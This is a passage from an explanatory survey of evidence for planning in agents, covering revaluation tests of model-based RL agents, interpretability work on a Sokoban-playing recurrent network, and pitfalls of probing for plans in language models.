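Van Seijen and colleagues also tried PlaNet, another agent that searches through a learned model. PlaNet could not solve this version of Mountain Car, probably because reaching an exit takes 80 to 120 steps. It is therefore unknown whether PlaNet can adapt there.

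### From a regret to a pass or fail

Two years later, Wan and colleagues revised the test, arguing that the regret depends on two abilities. In the second phase, an agent has to apply what it learns near T1 to places it is not visiting, which is the ability associated with planning. In the third phase, it can visit those places and relearn. Almost any agent can do this, and good exploration or a good representation speeds it up. When the regret is above 0, its size is therefore weak evidence about planning. The size also depends on the time limit and on where the test runs start. In a random environment, even a perfect planner sometimes ends up at the wrong exit, so its regret may not be 0.

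In the revised version, the experimenter compares the agent's average return with that of the best possible policy, using starting points from the whole environment. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return in both of the first two phases, and fails if it does so only in the first. An agent that never masters task A gets no verdict. The third phase now tests whether the agent can learn task B at all, since some agents stop exploring or lower their learning rates so far that they cannot adapt to any change.

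### Old values outside the search

Wan and colleagues identified four reasons why agents with a learned model fail revaluation tests. They found the first two by comparing three simple agents in the grid. The first agent had a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step. The second had the same model but updated only its current state. The third updated random states using a two-step model. All three learned task A at about the same speed, but only the first passed the test.

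In the second phase, the two failing agents received even less reward than Sarsa. Sarsa kept going to T1 and received a reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and received nothing.

The corridor shows how updating only the current state can cause this. After the second phase, the three squares nearest T1 have correct values of at most 1, but the fourth square still has its old value of 3.65. An agent that looks one step ahead from the fourth square compares 0.94 in front with 3.54 behind, so it steps back. There it finds the old 3.65 in front and steps forward again.

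Even with a perfect model, an agent that searches far ahead can choose the wrong exit if it uses old stored values wherever the search stops. T2 is 10 steps from the start, but the agent must search 29 steps ahead to choose it. At 28 steps, a plan that ends on a square with the old value of 3.65 still appears to be worth 3.65 × 0.97²⁸ = 1.56, which is more than the 1.52 for walking to T2.

Wan and colleagues think this first failure mode partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead (five in Atari games) and then uses its value function. The training targets for that function include values that MuZero calculated and stored on earlier visits. In the second phase, MuZero visits only the area around T1, so the targets for other places stay the same. This explanation may not fit every version of MuZero, because one training technique reruns the search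 on old experience to produce fresh targets.

The second way these agents can fail is by using a model that assumes the old policy, as the two-step and five-step models do. Better planning cannot fix this, because the model doesn't predict what happens if the agent takes a new route.

### Stale data and forgetting

The other two failure modes concern neural networks. Wan and colleagues found them by testing PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a version of Reacher in which the agent sees a two-jointed arm as a small image and moves its tip to one of two targets. PlaNet plans at decision time. In these experiments, it went through 25 rounds of refinement before it acted, comparing 4,000 candidate 50-step action sequences in each round. DreamerV2 plans only in the background, as Dyna does, to train the policy that chooses its actions.

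Neither agent passed. Both train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. With a large buffer, the old rewards of 4 at T1 stayed in the training data, so the models overestimated the new reward. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and added some random behavior, the prediction for T1 became correct. But the agents then had no experience from outside the area around T1 to train on, so their predictions for the rest of the environment became badly wrong, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

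If a share x of the stored arrivals at T1 are new, a network that learns the average reward will predict 4 − 3x. A planner in the middle of the corridor prefers T2 only when this prediction falls below 2, so more than two thirds of these arrivals must be new. But the agent spends the whole second phase near T1. In an ordinary buffer, which discards its oldest records first, this new experience eventually pushes out the records about T2 as well.

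Wan and colleagues modified a linear version of Dyna so that it passed a revaluation test. The agent's model used many separate features, so learning about one place barely affected predictions elsewhere, and the agent planned from situations it had visited. It came close to the best return on Mountain Car even when half of the car's actions had random effects. A neural network version failed with every setting they tried.

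### Where MuZero's model is accurate

A model can also be accurate only in the states the agent usually visits. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined MuZero agents trained on the balancing task Cart Pole, the landing game Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and the results of MuZero's own search, but not what the agent will see. The researchers gave the model a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with what the same actions really earned.

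MuZero's predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for its own usual behavior. They also grew as sequences became less likely under that behavior. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were particularly bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later.

He and colleagues then tested how well the model supported a search without the policy prior. They replaced the prior with one that gave every action equal weight, and they scored positions by simulating further moves instead of using the value function. This search worked with the true rules of the environment. With MuZero's learned model, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and it did much worse in Cart Pole than with the true rules. Besides saving time, the policy prior therefore keeps the search among actions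 for which the model is fairly accurate.

This arrangement works for a stable task but not for a revaluation test, in which the best action may be one the agent has rarely taken. It may also explain why MuZero adapted better on Mountain Car when its search tried more unusual actions, since MuZero would then have trained on a wider range of experience. He and colleagues did not run a revaluation test, so the connection to such tests is an inference. They suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by letting it find better plans.

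### Changing what the agent remembers

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to discard the old rewards at T1 without losing the information about T2. When a new record arrives and the buffer already holds enough records from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of those and keeps the records from distant states. To determine which states are nearby, a separate network learns from random behavior which states are one action apart.

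With the local-forgetting buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of Dyna all passed. On Reacher, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 with a large ordinary buffer and about 1 with local forgetting. With a small ordinary buffer it also predicted about 1, but it completely forgot the reward at T2. Local forgetting also needed far less storage. On Mountain Car, the Dyna agent kept about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

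In a small grid, two Dyna agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while during the second phase and then got worse. They did well while their buffers held enough new records from T1 and still had enough old ones from elsewhere. Whether an experimenter concluded that the agents could adapt would therefore have depended on when the experimenter tested them.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model into parts instead. The agents grouped states by reward, and in every run this produced one part for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. When an unfamiliar reward appeared, the agent deleted the old records for that region and retrained only the part that covered it. These agents adapted faster than those with local forgetting. They also passed two harder versions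 of the test, one with noisy rewards and one in which the area around T1 became slippery as well.

Both repairs are closely matched to the test. Dividing the world by reward works well when the only rewards are at two exits and one of those rewards changes. Both repairs also need good exploration at the start. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward. In their original Reacher task, a target was about 25 actions away on average, and they warn that longer tasks may require better planning too.

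The results are still very informative about what LoCA measures, because the agents that passed use their models in different ways.

| Agent | Searches when it acts? | Ordinary buffer | Local forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| DreamerV2 | No | Fails | Passes |
| Deep Dyna | No | Fails | Passes |

PlaNet compares thousands of action sequences whether it passes or fails, while DreamerV2 acts from a learned policy in both cases. The result depends on whether the agent kept its knowledge of the environment up to date, so a tester who knew only the result could not tell which agent searches. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that adapting in this way is impossible without an internal world model. Even if that is right, passing would not show that an agent searches with its model when choosing actions, because DreamerV2 uses its model only to train its policy.

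These agents all use designs from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not show how newer ones would do. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that a lifelong learning agent should have, and they know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten. They treat predicting consequences, comparing them and organizing actions to bring about the chosen ones as separate properties, because an agent can fail at one and still do the others, and each needs its own evidence.

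### People with the wrong model

People can also plan with a faulty model. In the two-step task, researchers usually interpret a general effect of reward as model-free learning, and most studies have found that people show both this effect and the pattern expected from planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2019), in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the reward effect comes from people misunderstanding the task. They showed that agents that only plan, but with an inaccurate model of the task, can look as if they combine planning with model-free learning, and they found that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways.

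Recall the volunteer who picks A, reaches yellow by the rare route and wins, so that yellow is worth 0.75 and green 0.5. A planner with the right transition probabilities switches to B. But perhaps the volunteer wrongly thinks that the last trip is a clue to the next one, and now puts the chance that A leads to yellow at 60% and the chance that B does at 40%. Then

value of A = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

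value of B = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

The volunteer predicts and compares the results of both options, then picks A again, as a model-free learner would. If some volunteers think this way, or one volunteer does so occasionally, the standard analysis will show a mixture of planning and model-free learning.

When Feher da Silva and Hare gave people more detailed instructions, their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of model-free learning. This is consistent with people having planned with a muddled model before. But the clearer instructions could also have persuaded people to plan when they would otherwise have relied on habit. The simulations are stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that a model-free pattern in someone's choices does not prove that they failed to plan. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, which describes this research, calls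 for researchers to reconsider common assumptions about both kinds of learning, in typical and atypical behavior.

Changes in the task can cause similar mistakes. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that fairly small changes in the task's design can substantially alter the choices that both planners and model-free agents make. A researcher who modifies the task therefore has to simulate both kinds of agent again before interpreting the results.

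### Finding the fault

An experimenter can often find out why an artificial agent failed by examining its parts, starting with whether the model has learned the change. Wan and colleagues mapped the rewards that the models of PlaNet and DreamerV2 predicted across the environment. A prediction of 2.5 at T1 suggests stale data, while a prediction of 4 would suggest that the model had learned almost nothing from the second phase.

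The model also has to be accurate far from the change, and the same maps show whether it still predicts a reward of 2 at T2. Because rewards are only part of the model, the experimenter should also test its predictions for routes the agent seldom takes, as He and colleagues did with unlikely action sequences.

If the model is accurate everywhere, the fault is probably in the planning. The experimenter can test this by making the agent search deeper, running more simulations, or recalculating the stored values that the search uses where it stops. A more direct way to tell a faulty model from faulty planning is to replace the learned model with the true rules and leave the planner unchanged. If the agent then passes, the learned model was at fault, but if it still fails, the fault is in its planning, including any old values it relies on.

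In the corridor, three different faults would send a planner the same way from the start.

| State of the agent after the change | Predicted reward at T1 | Predicted reward at T2 | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, thorough planning | 1 | 2 | Toward T2 |
| Stale data in the buffer | 2.5 | 2 | Toward T1 |
| Reward at T2 forgotten | 1 | 0 | Toward T1 |
| Accurate model, short search, old stored values | 1 | 2 | Toward T1 |

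These checks work on PlaNet and MuZero because engineers built them with a separate model that an experimenter can query or replace. A network without such a component might still contain a model in its activations, but the experimenter would have to find it first.

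## What did it take to show planning inside a Sokoban-playing network?

Unlike PlaNet and MuZero, the Sokoban-playing DRC agent has no separate world model that an experimenter could query. Researchers took about six years to get from the first behavioral signs that DRC agents plan to a partial description of the mechanism. They had to find the agent's future moves in its activations, change those activations to redirect it, and trace the weights that build its routes. Whether the mechanism counts as search is still open.

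### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player moves up, down, left or right on a grid and pushes any box in the way if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good. The standard levels in this research are 10 by 10 squares, including a wall around the edge, and have four boxes and four targets.

A DRC network has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each of its main layers stores a list of 32 numbers for every square and updates the list using the numbers for that square and its neighbors, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Researchers call each position in the list a channel. A channel holds one number per square, so researchers can draw it as a picture of the board.

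The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Most information travels only one square per layer, although a shortcut gives every square a summary of the whole board. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began earlier. After the third tick, a final part of the network picks the move.

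### Three behavioral signs of planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning purely by behavior, testing whether their agents generalized, learned from little data and benefited from extra thinking time.

To test the first property, they trained several kinds of network on 900,000 levels and then ran them on new levels. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the new levels. It beat two designs built for planning: I2A, which simulates possible futures, and the value iteration network, which imitates a standard planning calculation.

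| Network | Structure meant for planning? | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | No | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No | 92% |
| I2A | Yes | 84% |
| Value iteration network | Yes | 56% |

The agent also handled seven boxes instead of four, though its performance fell by 3.5%. To test the second property, Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) then did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, did 33.5 points worse. To test the third, they made trained agents stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, and the agents solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty.

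None of these results requires internal search. The plain convolutional network and the ResNet carry nothing over from one move to the next, yet they solved more than 90% of the unseen levels. They might search within a single pass, but their success rate cannot show whether they do. Rules about small patterns would also work well in new levels, which contain the same kinds of corners, corridors and doorways as old ones. Shared weights could help explain the efficient learning, since what the network learns about a box in one corner applies to similar corners in every level.

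The thinking-time test is more informative. Unlike a revaluation test, it keeps the world the same and changes how long the agent can compute. A policy that maps each picture to a move in a single pass gains nothing from standing still, so the improvement from waiting rules out the simplest kind of amortized policy. But it doesn't rule out slower calculations without planning. For example, a network could detect whether a box in a doorway cuts off part of the level by spreading a signal from the player through all the open squares. In a winding level the signal would take several steps to arrive, so waiting would help even if the network never compared two courses of action.

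### What the agent does with extra time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and examined why extra thinking steps improve its play. With six extra steps, the agent solved 6.9% of medium levels that it had failed without them, and failed 2.2% that it had solved. Much of the gain came from not pushing the first box onto a target too soon. On levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it would otherwise make this push about four steps too early, which can make the rest of the level impossible. Levels that needed more thinking also tended to have longer solutions.

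They then compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly expands the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The number of positions A* expands measures how much searching a level requires. If the DRC agent searched similarly, it should need more thinking time on levels where A* expands more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such correlation and concluded that the agent works differently. This is evidence against something like A* inside the network, but not against search in general. A search that judged positions another way would expand different ones, and a network that updates every square at once could extend many routes in the time it takes to extend one.

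The agent also gives itself extra time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, those agents stood still more often but wasted about the same number of steps in total. The agent had apparently learned to delay while it finished some computation, but its behavior did not show what it was computing.

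### Finding a plan in the activations

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and examined its internals. Their three conditions for planning were that the agent form plans, evaluate them and act on them.

They first had to guess what a plan might look like in the network. Because its memory has the same layout as the board, they guessed that it would store what is going to happen on each square. They tested for two concepts:

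- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

Both concepts concern the future, so the researchers could fill in the right answers only after an episode had ended.

They then trained linear probes to read these answers from the activations. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers, and outputs the answer with the highest weighted sum. A probe this small can't work out a route by itself, but it might use clues that are visible on the board. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the observation alone, meaning the contents of the squares.

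The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer, without learning anything about the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them. An answer's F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The averages below are for the network's third layer.

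| Concept | Squares the probe sees | Score from activations | Score from observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Probes that read activations scored far higher than the baseline. Including the neighboring squares in the input roughly doubled the baseline's score but raised the activation probes' score only a little, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square.

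Bush and colleagues also tested the alternative hypothesis that the agent stores its moves as an ordered list. They trained larger probes, which took a whole layer as input, to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than their baseline. The stored plan is therefore closer to a set of directions attached to squares of the board than to an ordered list of moves.

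Probes can detect information that a network never uses. At this stage, Bush and colleagues had shown that the agent's activations contained information that predicted its behavior, but not yet that this information influenced its behavior.

### How the plan changes before the first move

The probes can be used to map the agent's arrows across the whole board at every tick. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they meet. Some routes also change. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box, and a few ticks later they showed a longer route around it. In another, two boxes had routes to the same target until one switched to a different target.

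These levels were designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent corrects itself. A broader test used 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks. After each tick, the researchers compared the arrows with what the agent went on to do. The match improved over the 15 ticks, so the agent was using the time to refine its stored plan.

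Another experiment varied how far ahead the agent had to look. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. Another target was at the entrance, with a box beside it, and pushing this box straight onto its target would seal the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14. The arrows suggest that this was because a route grew backward from the far end, and the agent's first push changed once the route reached the entrance. The extra time needed therefore depended on how far a route had to grow, which is a much more specific result than finding that waiting helps in general.

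Bush and colleagues also changed some levels after the first few steps, much as an experimenter does in a revaluation test. In five examples, they added a wall that blocked a planned route, and each time the agent formed a new route. In another five, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three and ignored it in two. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops trying to improve them.

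Unlike the agent in the corridor with exits T1 and T2, this agent can see the whole board at every step, so it doesn't have to remember the change or work out what it means for distant squares. Even so, it missed the new route in two levels. An experimenter who saw only its behavior in those levels might have concluded that it doesn't plan.

### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the stored plan affects behavior, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe learns a list of 32 weights, w, for each answer, and it scores that answer by multiplying w with the square's activations, g, and adding up the results. The intervention adds w to the activations in the cell state, which is part of the layer's memory:

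g′ = g + w

The probe's score for that answer then rises from w · g to w · g + |w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. If the network reads its plan in a similar way, it should now act as if the answer were true.

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The intervention added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route until the agent had set off that way. The researchers counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

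| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random vectors in every layer. Results for random vectors varied greatly between sets, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's path in layer 3. Some random vectors must have diverted the agent often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it. Random vectors in layer 3 hardly ever changed a box's route in the intended way, so the probe vectors' 80.6% success rate for boxes is arguably stronger evidence than their 98.8% for the agent.

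Bush and colleagues also used interventions to help the agent. They built 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. Adding the missing part of the plan, such as a step into the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This is hard to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network, since random damage rarely makes an agent better at a puzzle.

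The agent was harder to steer in the hardest standard levels. There, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise intervention to change the direction of the next move. Editing the plan for a box produced the chosen direction 49.3% of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases. The agent tended to resist pushes that would obviously lose the level. Editing the plan for the agent's own path worked much less often, producing the chosen direction 7.1% of the time and at least one alternative in 20.7% of cases. After the intervention ended, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

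Bush and colleagues also tracked their network during training, saving a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more medium levels the agent solved with five extra steps. The two measures rose together, and copies whose plans improved more during the 15 ticks also gained more from the extra time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation would prove little without the interventions, but it connects the stored plan to the behavior that first suggested planning.

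### The weights that build a route

Probes and interventions revealed a plan but not how the network calculates it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that calculation in the network from the 2024 study. They found that individual channels already contain the plan, so they didn't need probes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

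The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, carry parts of the plan. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. To check their labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

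To start a route, the weights that process the picture switch on path channels next to boxes and targets. Small grids of weights called kernels then extend the route from there. For pushes to the right, a forward kernel switches on the square to the right of one that is already on, and a backward kernel switches on the square to the left.

Suppose a box is on the first of six squares in a row and the target is on the sixth. The agent has to push the box right from each of the first five squares. In a simplified version of the process, the channel for pushing right fills up like this:

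| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 1 | On | On | Off | On | On |
| 2 | On | On | On | On | On |

The two ends of the route meet after two rounds, while extending it only from the box would take four. Other kernels make the route turn by passing a signal from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than the ones that continue straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when something is in the way.

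Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which stops a route from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative numbers back along the route, erasing its last few squares. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from the target passed a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative numbers then spread back and weakened the route as far as the junction, where a different branch took over and led to the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through it.

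They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels where part of a route suddenly faded beside a negative square. Making the negative number positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the channels that store later moves, but in only 48.9% for those that store the next few moves. Negative numbers have other uses in the channels for the next few moves, including choosing between routes.

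The network makes that choice by having channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. When a box has two possible routes, both can be active at first, but a slightly stronger route eliminates the other within a step or two. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting two of these channels, both routes stayed active.

The account also helped researchers fix a limitation of the network. The 2024 study had found that the network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, however long it ran. The signal in the path channels faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. An explanation that only fitted the existing results would have been unlikely to identify the right weights to change.

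### How complete is the account?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse engineering as partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing memory outside the path channels lowered performance by 10.5%, so the non-path channels also contribute. Their analysis also mostly ignores the cell state, although replacing its carried-over contents with average values lowered performance by 21%.

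The channel labels are also approximate. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66 for channels that track boxes and 0.51 for those that track the agent. They consider these figures lower bounds because the method ignores gradual changes and rejected routes.

Two kinds of behavior remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. This can save steps, but the account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent's starting position by one square, can also change which plan it chooses.

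The main parts of the mechanism seem to recur across training runs. Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random initial weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

### How does the network judge its plans?

The evidence is weakest for the second of the three conditions, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation mainly from examples in which the agent drops a bad route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number inside the network that represented the value of each plan, and found none. Probes could predict the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but they probably did so by counting the squares the agent was going to visit.

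By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had come to see the path channels themselves as similar to a value function. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network chooses the strongest one. But a route's strength does not measure the reward it will earn. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so a shorter route should have a higher value, but the network usually chooses shorter routes only because they connect sooner.

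In one experiment, researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one because its signal was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

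The network predicts some consequences, since its kernels represent where a push will move a box and which moves a wall prevents. It also rejects routes that fail. Among routes that work, though, it seems to choose by speed and signal strength rather than by comparing their total costs, as A* does. This counts as evaluation only by a looser standard.

### Does this count as search?

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but had not found two plans present at once or a mechanism for choosing between them.

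In a level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network's path channels before one suppressed the other. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that parts of the trained network correspond to the four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for choosing a plan.

If generating and comparing candidate routes counts as internal search, the two competing routes are a small example of it. But the process is quite unlike a textbook search algorithm such as A*, which represents the positions of the player and every box after each move it considers. The DRC network represents the routes for all the boxes on a single map. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that knowing the direction of every future push does not determine which box to move first.

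The network therefore seems to search for routes rather than for sequences of whole board positions. This may be why the number of nodes that A* expands did not predict the network's thinking time, since the network can extend routes for four boxes in parallel. In a rare failure, the agent pushed one box onto a target, removed it to make room for a second, and repeated the exchange indefinitely. Searching for routes may explain this too, because each box had a sensible route but the two routes did not work together.

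Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires both a search process and an internal objective. The network has a search process of a kind, but an internal objective is harder to identify. Its tendency to choose short routes depends on how fast signals spread, and no part of the network is known to represent route length as something to minimize. Whether the network qualifies depends on whether the strength of a path channel counts as a represented objective.

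### Beyond one network and one game

The DRC network's plan is a useful guide to behavior only within limits. The final part of the network accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so to test it on larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes that read the next move. The modified agent showed some generalization, since it had never trained on larger boards, but it solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions.

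Other networks may store similar plans without showing the same behavior. For a ResNet trained on Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the score for DRC(3,3). The ResNet has no memory between moves, so it has to rebuild its plan each time, improving it from layer to layer within a single pass. Standing still for extra steps could not help such a network, so the thinking-time test would not detect its plan.

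Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is especially well suited to building routes from both ends, because boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which helped the researchers guess what to look for. In networks without such a layout, researchers have much less to guide them in choosing which concepts to probe for.

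## When do probes and interventions mislead about planning?

A probe can appear to detect a plan in a network that has never formed one, because a competent agent's future moves are often predictable from its present state. Suppose an agent walks toward T1 from every square of the corridor, computing only its next step, and its activations record which square it is on. A probe trained to predict the agent's later positions from these activations can learn where the agent goes from each square. It can then predict that the agent will be five squares closer to T1 in five steps, even though the agent never computes that far ahead.

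Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler example, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, although the model only has to add two each time.

### Controls for probes

The most direct control is a baseline probe that receives only the observation. The Sokoban probes easily beat this baseline. The comparison is fair only if the baseline receives everything the network received, which for a recurrent network includes earlier observations. Even then, the activations may have an advantage unrelated to plans. For example, a network might compute which box is closest to a free target, and a small probe could predict the next push from that fact but not from the raw observation.

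Researchers also train probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, but its activations still contain scrambled information about the input, which a powerful probe may be able to unscramble. If the probe succeeds on the copy, it is computing the answer itself rather than reading out something the network learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for memorization by probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a language model's activations. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorized them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one its selectivity. Suppose a probe predicts an agent's future directions with 90% accuracy.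 If it also reaches 85% when each type of square is assigned a random direction, the 90% is weak evidence that the activations encode the agent's future directions. If it reaches only 30%, the activations probably contain the directions in an accessible form.

Limiting the size of the probe serves the same purpose. A probe large enough to contain a chess engine could find the best line of play from the board position alone. A linear probe can't do that, but it will also miss a plan that the network encodes nonlinearly, so its failure doesn't prove there is no plan.

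These controls show whether a simple probe can read the information from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

### An animal that the model had not planned

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated this gap in language models. They repeated a type of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of planning, in which a probe predicts a feature of a model's answer before the model starts writing it. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to write a next sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories, usually 600 or more, in which the model chose one of its four most common animals. They then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt.

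In the open Qwen-3 family, the probe's average F1 score for the four animals was near 0.6 for the models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and below 0.5 for the others. Guessing at random among four equally common animals would score 0.25.

If the activations at the end of the prompt contained a decision to write about a fox, copying them into another story should produce a fox there. Hanna and Ameisen paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last position's activations in every layer from one prompt to the other. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. Hanna and Ameisen could not run this test on the 32-billion-parameter model, so the causal evidence covers only one of the two Qwen-3 models with high probe scores.

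The probe may have detected only the story's setting, since a garden and a farm suggest different animals. However, the copied activations affected only one position, and the model could still use the rest of the original story, so a plan spread over several positions might have survived. Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to think planning unlikely. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but those adjectives would suit many animals, so the model did not have to choose the fox in advance to write them.

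### When a later word shapes earlier ones

Hanna and Ameisen call the two conditions in their definition forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that fit the later one. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But this would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" before the name whatever the capital was called.

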